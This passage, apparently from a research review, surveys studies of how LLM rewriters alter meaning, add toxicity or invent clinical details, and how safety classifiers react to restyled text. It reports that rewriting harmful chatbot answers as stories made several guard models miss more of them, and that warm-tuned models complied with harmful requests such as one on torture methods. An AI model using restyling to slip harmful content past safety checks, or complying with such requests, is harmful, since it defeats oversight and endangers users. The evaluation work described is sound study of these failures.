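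Broader instructions led to larger changes in content. Another student listed the objections to self-driving cars, including situations the technology is not equipped to handle. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5-mini reduced the list to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation, then called continued deployment "the responsible course". The same kind of rewrite would remove the side effects from a medicine leaflet and recommend the medicine instead.

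Abdulhai and colleagues measured such changes across all the essays by the distance between the embeddings of each draft and its revisions. They plotted the embeddings in the two dimensions along which the essays varied most. The students' own revisions moved short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained none of the students' own essays.

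The shifts for grammar edits were small, though. When the models didn't see the expert's comments, their grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so following them would have changed the content even in a grammar edit. The larger shift is therefore weak evidence of what models do when they have only grammar to fix.

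The paper's "minimal edits" condition has a similar problem. The prompt in the appendix tells the model to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count", which allows it to change every sentence. Under that prompt, and measured with a different embedding model, GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.24 to 0.29, compared with about 0.05 for grammar edits. A narrow instruction seems to limit a model's changes considerably, but it did not stop Claude from reversing an argument.

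### What embedding distance can miss

The size of the shift in an essay's embedding is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. If the embedding were the average of the embeddings of the essay's 30 sentences, reversing the meaning of one sentence would move the essay's embedding only a thirtieth as far as the sentence's own. Claude's reversed reason could therefore produce only a very small shift. Embeddings also reflect vocabulary and tone, so a revision that made an essay more formal could move its embedding a long way without changing any of its claims.

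Abdulhai and colleagues measured vocabulary separately, using a divergence that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often. Student revisions clustered between 0.2 and 0.3. Under the general prompt, Claude's revisions averaged 0.476, and Claude distorted the essays least of the three models. With that prompt, the models used 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives than the drafts and 40 to 60 per cent fewer pronouns. These figures are evidence of heavy rewriting, but they don't measure how many of the students' claims survived. Abdulhai and colleagues rely on reading examples for their finding that models often changed a student's conclusion.

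In a trial by the same researchers, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who had GPT-4o-mini generate much of the text, the share of essays that took neither side was 69 per cent higher than among people writing alone. But the model was mostly composing new text, so the result is weaker evidence about rewriting.

### One edit and twenty edits

A more exact method is to compare a document's facts one by one. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote programs to do this for 52 kinds of document, including recipes, accounting ledgers and subtitles. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and weights them 40, 40 and 20 per cent in its score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

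To avoid writing a correct answer for every task, they used only edits that a second instruction can undo. For example, one instruction splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and another merges the files back in date order. If *s* is the original document, *t* the edited version and *ŝ* the restored one, then

$$t = \text{LLM}(s;\, x_{\text{forward}}), \qquad \hat{s} = \text{LLM}(t;\, x_{\text{back}}), \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s})$$

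A perfect editor would return the original and score 100 per cent. Laban and colleagues chained ten of these round trips (20 edits) and tested 19 models on 310 sets of documents. The table shows the three best models and one older one. A large failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure by 2 edits | Runs with a large failure by 20 edits |
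|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of about 25 per cent of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50 per cent. A tone rewriter normally edits a message once, so the 25 per cent figure doesn't apply to it. The earliest scores come after two edits. If each edit lost the same amount, a single edit by one of the three best models would lose roughly 1.6 to 3 per cent.

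Losses accumulate more slowly than these first scores suggest. If every round trip had done as much damage as the first, Gemini would have finished at about 72 and the other two at about 55. But the decline continued, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60 when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits. Losses can also accumulate in a pipeline that changes a message's tone, then its reading level, then its language, because each step works from the previous step's output.

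The averages also misrepresent a typical edit. Models completed some round trips almost perfectly but lost 10 to 30 points or more in others, and these large failures caused about 80 per cent of all the damage. An operator who spot-checks a rewriter may therefore see nothing wrong. At Gemini's large-failure rate of 6.5 per cent, an operator who inspected 20 round trips would have about a one-in-four chance of finding no large failure.

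Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to notice. A program that compares lengths can detect a missing paragraph but not a changed quantity. General-purpose comparisons also did badly, accounting for at most a quarter of the variation in the specialised programs' scores, even with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

The benchmark is harsher than rewriting a short message because its documents were thousands of tokens long and the models also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that they didn't need. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. The benchmark is milder in another respect, because its tasks mostly reorganise documents, while an instruction to sound playful pushes the model to reword each sentence.

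In May 2026 the researchers clarified in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the benchmark was a stress test with little human oversight, and that working systems can limit the damage with verification steps. The best models they tested date from early 2026. Newer models have come out since and may well do better, given that scores in the GPT family rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between versions released 16 months apart.

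### Details that nobody supplied

Changing a text's voice can add facts even when none are lost. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 patient cases from medical exam questions and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each in three voices: a clinician, a patient who talks about money and work, and a patient who talks about family and tradition.

A model checked that every original fact was still there, and the researchers regenerated any retelling that failed. Three physicians then read 300 of the retellings and found no fact omitted or altered. But when Singh and colleagues asked other models to list what was new, 79 to 94 per cent of the patients' versions, depending on the voice and the judging model, contained at least one added clinically relevant detail, such as a home remedy or an exposure. Nearly all of these additions would have passed a check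 for missing facts.

Length may be part of the cause, since a model that has to write more text in character has to add material. The prompts for the patients' voices asked for slightly longer texts, and Gemini produced texts more than twice as long as its clinical versions. It also ran at a higher temperature for those voices.

Singh and colleagues then reversed the process. They had 11 open models, with between 3 and 24 billion parameters, rewrite the accounts as clinical case descriptions. The prompt told the models to keep the age and every number, and to add nothing. A separate model compared each rewrite with the account it came from:

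| Voice of the account | Rewrites with an invented vital sign, lab value or dose | Share of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 8% | 96% |
| Patient, money and work | 29% | 84% |
| Patient, family and tradition | 19% | 81% |

34 per cent of the rewrites of patients' accounts stated an age in figures that the patient hadn't given, with a median error of eight years. About half of the patients' accounts contained no explicit age in figures, but clinical case descriptions nearly always open with one, so the models added one. They also often wrote stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies", and a doctor who believed that phrase might not ask about allergies.

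Some of the invented values seem to have come from the models' training. About 12 per cent matched those in the original exam question, which the models couldn't see but may have memorised.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Gemma-3-12B invented details in 5 per cent of its rewrites of the patients' accounts and Ministral-8B in 39 per cent. No clinician checked the comparison model's findings, so the exact rates are uncertain. Singh and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models.

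The models' accuracy on the exam questions still rose by 3.9 percentage points when they worked from their own clinical rewrites instead of the patients' accounts. Although each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 1 point, the clearer presentation more than made up for this. An average gain is a reasonable goal in an exam, but in a health service it would not excuse sending one patient an invented dose. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the patient's own account in front of the clinician.

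### Changing text that was already right

Translation researchers have long studied automatic post-editing, in which one system corrects another's translation. A good editor has to recognise which sentences to leave alone, and language models are often bad at this. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) tested models on editing drafts by human translators. The Gemma-4 models left 6 to 8 per cent of the drafts unchanged, and the Qwen3 models only 1 to 3 per cent. The human editor intervened far less. Some of the drafts surely had room for improvement, so these figures measure how readily the models edit, not their error rate.

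Editing less can be better. In *LangMark* (2025), a test of post-editing in several languages, GPT-4o was the only closed model that consistently improved the machine translations, though not in Portuguese. Models also over-edit computer code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examines this in models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

One possible remedy is to let the rewriter make only the changes it is confident about. Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but Wrong*, tested that idea on translations from English into Sinhala, using small models that they had trained on corrections by professionals. For each token *y*, they reduced the model's probability *p* by a penalty for departing from the existing translation:

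$$\hat{p}(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-\lambda d}$$

Here *d* is 0 if the token appears at about the same place in the existing translation and 1 if it doesn't. The model edits freely when λ is 0 and copies the existing translation when λ is large. If its edits were useful on average, some setting between these extremes should beat copying.

On literary texts, none did. Wijesiri and colleagues counted the edits needed to turn each result into the professional's version, as a percentage of that version's length. In one run, Gemma 3 1B, one of the three models they trained, scored 25.84 when it could edit freely. The score improved steadily as the penalty rose, then levelled off at 24.97. The untouched translation scored 24.98.

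They then relaxed the penalty wherever the model was confident. The scores got worse, rising to between 25.3 and 25.7, which suggests that confidence did not identify the good edits. On news and Wikipedia articles, where the professionals had edited more consistently, the trained models' edits did help.

A worse score here doesn't always indicate a change in meaning, because about half of the professionals' edits to the literary texts were purely stylistic. But the results still suggest that a designer shouldn't rely on a rewriter's confidence to protect a warning, since a model can make an unnecessary change with high confidence.

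### Findings that lose their limits

Scientific writing depends on qualifications such as "in this sample" and "may", which a rewriter can easily treat as clutter. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. A summary might omit the group the study tested, change "was effective" to "is effective", or turn a result into advice.

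Most of the models broadened the findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Summaries have to leave things out, so a rewriter that keeps the text at full length might do better. However, simplifying a text for a younger reader creates much the same pressure to remove qualifications. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

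Common measures of fidelity barely detect such losses. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) evaluates abstracts rewritten by 23 language model versions on embedding similarity, the shares of numbers and capitalised terms kept, and the change in length. A rewrite that only changed "may reduce" to "reduces" would score perfectly on numbers and capitalised terms, and almost perfectly on the other two measures.

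Two people also compared rewrites by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick with the originals. Both independently noted lost details, changed notation and undefined abbreviations. A rewrite can keep all the original terms and still be less informative, for example if it leaves an abbreviation undefined.

### Headlines that editors had approved

News organisations have encountered something close to a check-then-rewrite pipeline, in which an editor approves a headline and another company's software rewords it before readers see it.

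In December 2024, the BBC complained to Apple about a feature that condenses several phone notifications into one line. A summary of BBC News alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. In January 2025, another summary included the false claim that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship. He had won his semi-final, but the final hadn't started. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month.

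Google tried rewriting headlines in Discover, the news feed on its phones and in its app. The Verge reported in December 2025 on an article from the technology site Ars Technica that warned readers not to expect a games machine to be priced like a console. Discover showed it under the headline "Steam Machine price revealed", although the manufacturer had not revealed a price. Another headline, "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", appeared above a story about one German shop's sales in a single week.

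These cases show that a careful human check does not protect text against errors introduced by a later rewrite. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many summaries and headlines were accurate. The false statement about Mangione appeared as a notification from the BBC, so readers also had reason to blame the BBC for an error it didn't make.

### Four kinds of error

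Most of the errors fall into four groups, although a single rewrite can contain several of them. A toxicity filter would miss nearly all of the examples:

| Error | Example | Could a toxicity filter detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | An age, a dose or "no known drug allergies" that the patient never mentioned | Only if the added words are themselves toxic |
| Omission | A list of objections shrinks to "imperfect" | No, because the filter scores only the words that remain |
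| Change of strength | "Perhaps" disappears, or "do not" becomes "best not" | Rarely, because both versions are polite |
| Corrupted detail | 200 grams of butter become 800, or a semi-final becomes a final | No, because the wrong detail is as inoffensive as the right one |

The Mangione summary is a partial exception, since a filter for violence or self-harm might have flagged it. But the filter would have flagged it for its subject rather than its falsehood. The same filter could also have flagged an accurate headline about the murder Mangione was accused of, and it would have passed the false report about the darts.

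A more capable guard model with some medical knowledge might flag an absurd dose, but it couldn't flag an invented blood pressure of 130 over 85, because that reading is ordinary. The only sign of the error is that the reading doesn't appear in the patient's account, so a check needs access to both the account and the rewrite.

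## Can rewriting make a safe text harmful?

A rewriting error counts towards *a*, the harm-introduction rate, only if it makes a safe draft harmful. Dropping "perhaps" from a student's essay, for example, is an error but probably doesn't make the essay harmful. The closest thing to a direct measurement of *a* comes from machine translation, where researchers have for several years counted toxic words in translations of inoffensive sentences.

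### Insults that the translator added

Translation researchers use the term "added toxicity" when a translation contains toxic language and its source doesn't. Deleted toxicity is the reverse and corresponds to *b*, the harm-removal rate. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which introduces translation models for 1,600 languages, focuses on added toxicity because it bothers users of translations more than deleted toxicity does.

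In an early large study, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used the NLLB model to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences make up HolisticBias, a dataset built by inserting descriptions of people into templates to produce sentences such as "I am a disabled parent." The team counted a translation as toxic if it contained a word from a list of toxic words in that language. None of the original English sentences contained a listed word.

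The share of toxic translations ranged from 0 to 5 per cent and was below 1 per cent in all but 13 languages. The upper limit is artificial because the team dropped languages above 5 per cent, judging their word lists to be faulty.

Word lists ignore context, so native speakers read every flagged translation in a sample of languages. The last column below divides the translations they confirmed as toxic by the total number of sentences:

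| Language | Flagged | Confirmed | Confirmed share of all translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 1.05% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 1.01% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 0.39% |
| French | 898 | 897 | 0.19% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 0.16% |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 0.03% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 20 | 0.004% |

In the invented example of 100,000 drafts, a rate of 0.3 per cent more than doubled the share of harmful messages. The Spanish rate is higher than that, and the Catalan rate is close to the example's break-even point.

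But the sentences were unusually likely to produce toxic translations, since nearly all of them describe someone's body, sexuality, religion or other identity. Some also weren't safe to begin with. In some templates, the speaker hates a group or thinks its members "are the worst", which a word list passes because each word is inoffensive. Translations of these templates were among the most likely to contain a toxic word. The counts therefore include hostile sentences that became cruder as well as safe sentences that became toxic, and only the safe sentences that became toxic belong in *a*.

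Ordinary sentences produce far fewer cases. On formal sentences from a standard translation test, the same reviewers' method confirmed four toxic items in Kinyarwanda, one in simplified Chinese and none in the other languages. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which covers speech translation, had people check word-list hits on two datasets. They found that 97 to 98 per cent of the hits on HolisticBias were toxic, but 81 to 84 per cent of those on Fleurs, a more ordinary dataset, were false alarms. An operator who ran a word list over everyday messages could therefore overestimate *a* about fivefold.

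### Classifiers and newer translators

More recent studies also use trained classifiers, which can detect insults that aren't on any word list. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2024) extended the template method to about 6 million sentences in eight languages. A word list detected added toxicity in up to 1.7 per cent of translations, and a classifier detected it in up to 2.3 per cent.

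*Omnilingual MT* brings the measurements up to date and includes translators built on large language models. Its classifier gives each text a raw toxicity score, *z*. Since a classifier may be harsher in one language than another, the team first subtracts μ, the average score of professionally written, non-toxic sentences in the same language. Added toxicity is then the rise from source to translation:

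$$\Delta = (z_{\text{translation}} - \mu_{\text{translation}}) - (z_{\text{source}} - \mu_{\text{source}})$$

Suppose a source scores −4 in a language that averages −5, and its translation scores −1 in a language that averages −3. The source is 1 point above its language's average and the translation is 2 points above, so Δ, the difference between these, is 1. The team flags a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and the classifier gives the translation more than a 20 per cent probability of being toxic. Without the second condition, the team would also flag translations that were more toxic than their source but still very mild.

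| Translator | Flagged, into English | Flagged, out of English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-3B (2022 design) | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA (language model) | 0.52% | 0.06% |
| Gemma-3-27B (language model) | 0.25% | 0.06% |

These are averages over 207 languages. Both language models did better than the older system when translating into English, and all four systems performed similarly when translating out of English. The paper concludes that none of them adds a meaningful amount of toxicity, but warns that its test sentences may not be the kind that lead to it.

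The classifier's limited accuracy is another reason for caution. Given one toxic and one non-toxic sentence in the same language, it scores the toxic one higher about 86 per cent of the time on average. When real cases are as rare as one in 1,000, it will produce many false alarms. The evaluation was also automatic. The figures are therefore better evidence that the rate is low than of its exact value.

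### Where the toxic words come from

A translator can add an insult by mistranslating a word or by inventing one. Costa-jussà and colleagues give an example of each. In a Catalan translation, "gangly", describing a child, became a word that means "bastard". A French translation of "I love being chubby" added a vulgar word with no counterpart in the English.

To find out how common each cause was, the researchers estimated how much of each translated word the model had drawn from the source sentence rather than from the words it had already written. They treated a source contribution below 40 per cent as a sign of invention. Among toxic words that matched a description in the source, 45.6 per cent were above that threshold, so mistranslation probably explains much of the problem. Better translation wasn't clearly safer, though. Across languages, the correlation between translation quality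 and added toxicity was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The translator can also handle the same word safely in one sentence and make it toxic in another. The description "queer" appeared in about 780 sentences, and the translator made it toxic in 374 of them in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan. A designer who saw one polite French translation would have learned little about the rest.

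Engineers can remove much of this toxicity while the translator is running. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) checks whether the output contains a toxic word with no counterpart in the input. If it does, the program adjusts the model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word, and searches for a translation again. This cut added toxicity by 57 per cent across 164 languages and kept 99.5 per cent of the translation quality. A simpler method, MinTox, filters the candidate translations instead. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) reports that MinTox removed between 25 and 95 per cent of added toxicity. The translation systems in *Seamless* (2023) include mitigation of this kind.

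Neither method intervenes when the source is toxic, because a translator is supposed to reproduce what the speaker said. Both can repair only what the detector finds.

A tone rewriter that stays in one language has fewer chances to confuse "gangly" with an insult. But an instruction to sound like a pirate or a sulky teenager encourages rude words, while a translator is meant to keep the tone of its source. The translation rates show that a rewriter can add toxicity to a harmless sentence unprompted, but an operator can't use them to estimate how often a particular tone rewriter will do so.

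### Fifty rewrites in a row

When language models rewrite text in their default voice, toxicity mostly falls. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each text five times, so each combination of model and instruction had 100 chains.

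At each step, a classifier estimated the probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. These scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near 0. To describe the drift, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the score after 50 steps, *p*₅₀, from the starting score, *p*₀:

$$p_{50} = I + s\,p_0$$

If *s* is between −1 and 1, the score settles over repeated runs to an attractor at *I*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures the strength of the pull toward it. With invented values of 0.01 for *I* and 0.1 for *s*, a very rude text that starts at 0.9 scores 0.10 after 50 steps and 0.02 after 100, then settles at about 0.011.

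Repeated processing pulled toxicity toward a particular level more strongly than it pulled positivity, reading difficulty or length. The pull was weakest for "rephrase", the instruction closest to a meaning-preserving rewrite, and strongest for "continue". Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the pull, which makes sense if part of that training teaches them to avoid rude language.

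This suggests that for rudeness, *b* is high and *a* is low, at least with plain instructions. The evidence doesn't show much more than that. If *a* were 0.3 per cent, rewriting 100 safe texts would produce no harmful ones about three times in four, so an experiment of this size could easily miss it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of the three instructions asked for a persona. The classifier also measures only rudeness, so polite instructions for making a poison would score near 0.

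Systems built to remove toxicity have the same limitation. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers score them, usually by style transfer accuracy, which is the share of rewrites that a classifier labels non-toxic. If every input is toxic, that share estimates *b*. Since a system could score perfectly by replacing every text with "Hello", researchers also measure whether the rewrite keeps the meaning and reads fluently. But a rewrite that turns abusive medical misinformation into courteous medical misinformation does well on all three measures. And because these systems are instructed to remove toxicity, their scores are weak evidence of the *b* of a rewriter told only to sound cheerful.

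### Rewriting messages about self-harm

In *VEILED-SH*, a study from Singapore, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge text closer to harm than rude words. They built a set of about 10,000 messages that hint at distress, self-harm or suicide. They took real posts and had language models rewrite many of them as an opening message to a support chatbot, a search query or an answer on an intake form. They gave the models invented personas and told them to change the voice and format but preserve the facts, the emotion and the level of risk.

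Two authors each reviewed 180 rewrites, including 90 that both reviewed, for a total of 270 different rewrites. They judged that the rewriter had failed to preserve the severity in 10.1 per cent of cases, after weighting. With a sample of this size, chance alone could move that figure to between roughly 6 and 14 per cent.

The judgments are also uncertain, because severity is hard to infer from one indirect message. Tan and colleagues asked six practitioners to label the same 30 messages for intent, purpose and the right response. Two practitioners of the same type typically agreed on only about half of the labels that either had used.

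Tan and colleagues chose the rewriters in this test by trying 22 configurations and rejecting any that an automated judge marked as failing on severity more than 5 per cent of the time. Three models passed, but in their own review the researchers found a failure rate about twice that limit. The two rates may come from different samples, so the gap doesn't measure the judge's error exactly. Even so, it is a reason not to estimate *a* with a model judge alone.

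The 10.1 per cent is not an estimate of *a*, because it combines rewrites that turned vague distress into an acute crisis with rewrites that played a crisis down. More importantly, the rewritten texts were messages from users rather than replies to them. A user's message that loses its urgency is dangerous because whoever answers may not realise how serious the situation is, whereas a reply can do harm more directly, for example by omitting a crisis line. The study does show that rewriters often failed to preserve the level of risk even when explicitly instructed to, and such a failure could lead to a death.

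### Warm models and warm rewrites

Several experiments have found that models trained to sound warm make more mistakes or comply with more dangerous requests. These experiments don't show whether rewriting an answer in a warmer tone has the same effect. A model trained to sound warm produces content and tone together, so the tone can affect the content. A rewriter starts with an existing answer, so measuring its effect requires comparing that answer with the rewritten version.

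*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes five models trained on 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots, with each reply rewritten in a warmer style but with the same content. On questions about general knowledge, common myths, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models had error rates that were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a test of refusals would not have revealed the problem.

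As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggested that the warm models made more errors because of their warmth rather than the extra training.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They argue that the experiment lacked a neutral control. To provide one, they trained three models on 15,870 conversations with unaltered replies. These models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74 to 65 per cent on questions about common myths, whether it was trained on the warm or the unaltered replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to the mismatch between long casual conversations and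 short factual tests. That doesn't explain why cold replies did so little damage in the earlier experiment, unless their directness happened to suit the tests.

They also measured how often the models responded safely to 700 risky prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 84% | 79% |
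| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 89% | 86% |

Training on the warmer rewrites lowered safety in two models and raised it in the third, compared with training on the original replies. Differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models on replies that GPT-4o had made warmer, then tested their safety with two sets of harmful requests. Two of the four complied with more requests from the first set than before the training, and one gave harmful responses more often on the second. The second set's count may include some harmless answers, because any answer without a recognisable refusal counted as harmful. When asked how to torture someone, one warm model gave a reply that named methods and included the phrase "here for you every step of the way".

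In the same experiment, Cheung and Yang got better results by changing both sides of the conversations, making the users blunt and sceptical and having the assistant respond warmly while calming things down. All four models then did better on both sets than before any training and still sounded warm, so a warm tone doesn't have to make a model less safe. But none of the versions in this experiment used the original conversations unchanged, so it doesn't answer Shi and colleagues' question about how much damage comes from the training itself.

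These results give designers some reason to prefer a plain model followed by a rewriter over a single warm model that answers directly, because the plain model determines the facts before the rewriter adds warmth. However, the results don't show that the rewriter will keep those facts unchanged.

The best direct evidence in this group is a small quality check in which Cheung and Yang read 100 of their rewritten examples and judged that 95 had kept their content. Given the sample size, the share with changed content could plausibly be from 2 to 11 per cent. They did not judge whether any of the examples had become harmful.

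### Measuring the two rates directly

To settle the question, researchers could restyle drafts that have passed a safety check and have people label both versions for harm without knowing which is which. None of the studies above does this for a change of tone. The translation study comes closest, but its check was a word list, and its reviewers looked for toxic words rather than harm in general.

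*a* is hard to estimate mainly because such a low rate requires many labels, and *b* mainly because harmful drafts are scarce. In the invented example, only 200 of the 97,220 drafts that passed were harmful, so a tester would have to label nearly 50,000 of the passed drafts to find 100 harmful ones.

Labelling errors would then distort the result badly. If people recognised every harmful text but wrongly called 1 per cent of safe ones harmful, they would label about 1,170 of the passed drafts harmful, and 970 of those labels would be wrong. After the rewrite, new labellers would correctly call nearly all of those 970 safe. If *b* were really 10 per cent, it would appear to be more than 80 per cent, because the test would count these drafts as harmful ones that the rewriter had made safe. To avoid this, a tester needs several independent labels on every draft that someone calls harmful, before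 it is rewritten.

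## Do safety classifiers judge a rewrite as they judged the original?

When a guard model passes a draft but flags its rewrite, the rewriter may have made a safe text harmful, or the text may be as safe as before but scored differently because of its new wording. Only the first case belongs in *a*, the harm-introduction rate. An operator can count these changes to avoid the expense of labelling tens of thousands of texts by hand, but the count will include both cases.

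Take the 97,020 safe drafts that passed the check in the invented example, and suppose again that the rewriter makes 0.3 per cent of them harmful. Suppose also that the guard model catches 90 per cent of the harmful rewrites and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the safe ones:

| | Guard passes the rewrite | Guard flags the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite is still safe | 96,245 | 484 |
| Rewrite has become harmful | 29 | 262 |

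Nearly two-thirds of the 746 flags are on safe texts. An operator who counted every flagged text as harmful would estimate *a* at 0.77 per cent, more than twice its true value. To tell the two events apart, researchers need rewrites that people have judged for harm without relying on the guard.

### One hundred responses in three styles

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment of this kind in *Know Thy Judge*, using 100 chatbot responses from JailbreakBench, a public test set. Half were harmful and half were safe, according to the majority of three human annotators. The researchers had a language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrite each response three times, as a bulleted list, a formal news item and a story. They told it to change only the style and keep the same keywords and information.

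People labelled the new versions for harm without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the original ones at a rate of 1.0 for the lists and stories and 0.99 for the news items. Because the texts were as harmful or as harmless as before, almost any change in a safety classifier's error rate comes from the classifier.

The team tested four classifiers. Two of them, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, appeared earlier. The others were ShieldGemma 9B, from Google, and a classifier built for the HarmBench safety benchmark. The first four columns of figures give the share of harmful responses that each one missed, and the last two give the share of safe responses that it flagged:

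| Classifier | Missed, original | Missed, list | Missed, news | Missed, story | Wrongly flagged, original | Wrongly flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

With 50 harmful responses, a difference of 0.02 is one response. The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of them in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard's misses rose from 1 to 6, which is weaker evidence because even if only five verdicts changed, they would all change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

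The first three classifiers also flagged fewer safe responses when those responses were rewritten as stories. They seem more lenient toward stories in general, while Llama Guard was slightly stricter. A separate threshold for each style might correct some of this, but probably not all of it, because all four classifiers made more errors in total on the stories than on the originals.

Three of the four classifiers caught more harm in the plain text than in the finished story. This favours checking the text before a storytelling persona rewrites it, since an operator who moved the check to the end would miss some of that harm. The advantage applies only to harm that was already in the draft.

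The experiment used one restyling model and responses that people found easy to label. None of the responses were like the sleeping-medicine message, where a person might also be unsure whether the playful version is harmful.

### How to count a flip

In a larger study, *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) examined how often rewording changes a classifier's verdict. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and wrote several paraphrases of each answer. It then discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning.

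Each guard gave every text a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, although the formula for OpenGuardrails reverses this scale. A text passes at 0.5 or above. In one example, a guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and the equally harmless refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which fails.

Pinneri and Louizos count a flip when at least one paraphrase in a set gets a different verdict from the original. They report the rate separately for originals that scored up to 0.25 (confidently unsafe), from there to 0.75 (ambiguous), and 0.75 or more (confidently safe):

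| Guard model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |

These rates are for whole sets of paraphrases, and a set with more paraphrases has more chances to contain a flip. If each paraphrase flips independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one flip among *n* paraphrases is

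$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 1 per cent and ten paraphrases, that is 9.6 per cent. An operator normally sends one rewrite of each draft, so the relevant rate is the one for a rewrite picked at random from each set, which is no higher than the rate in the table.

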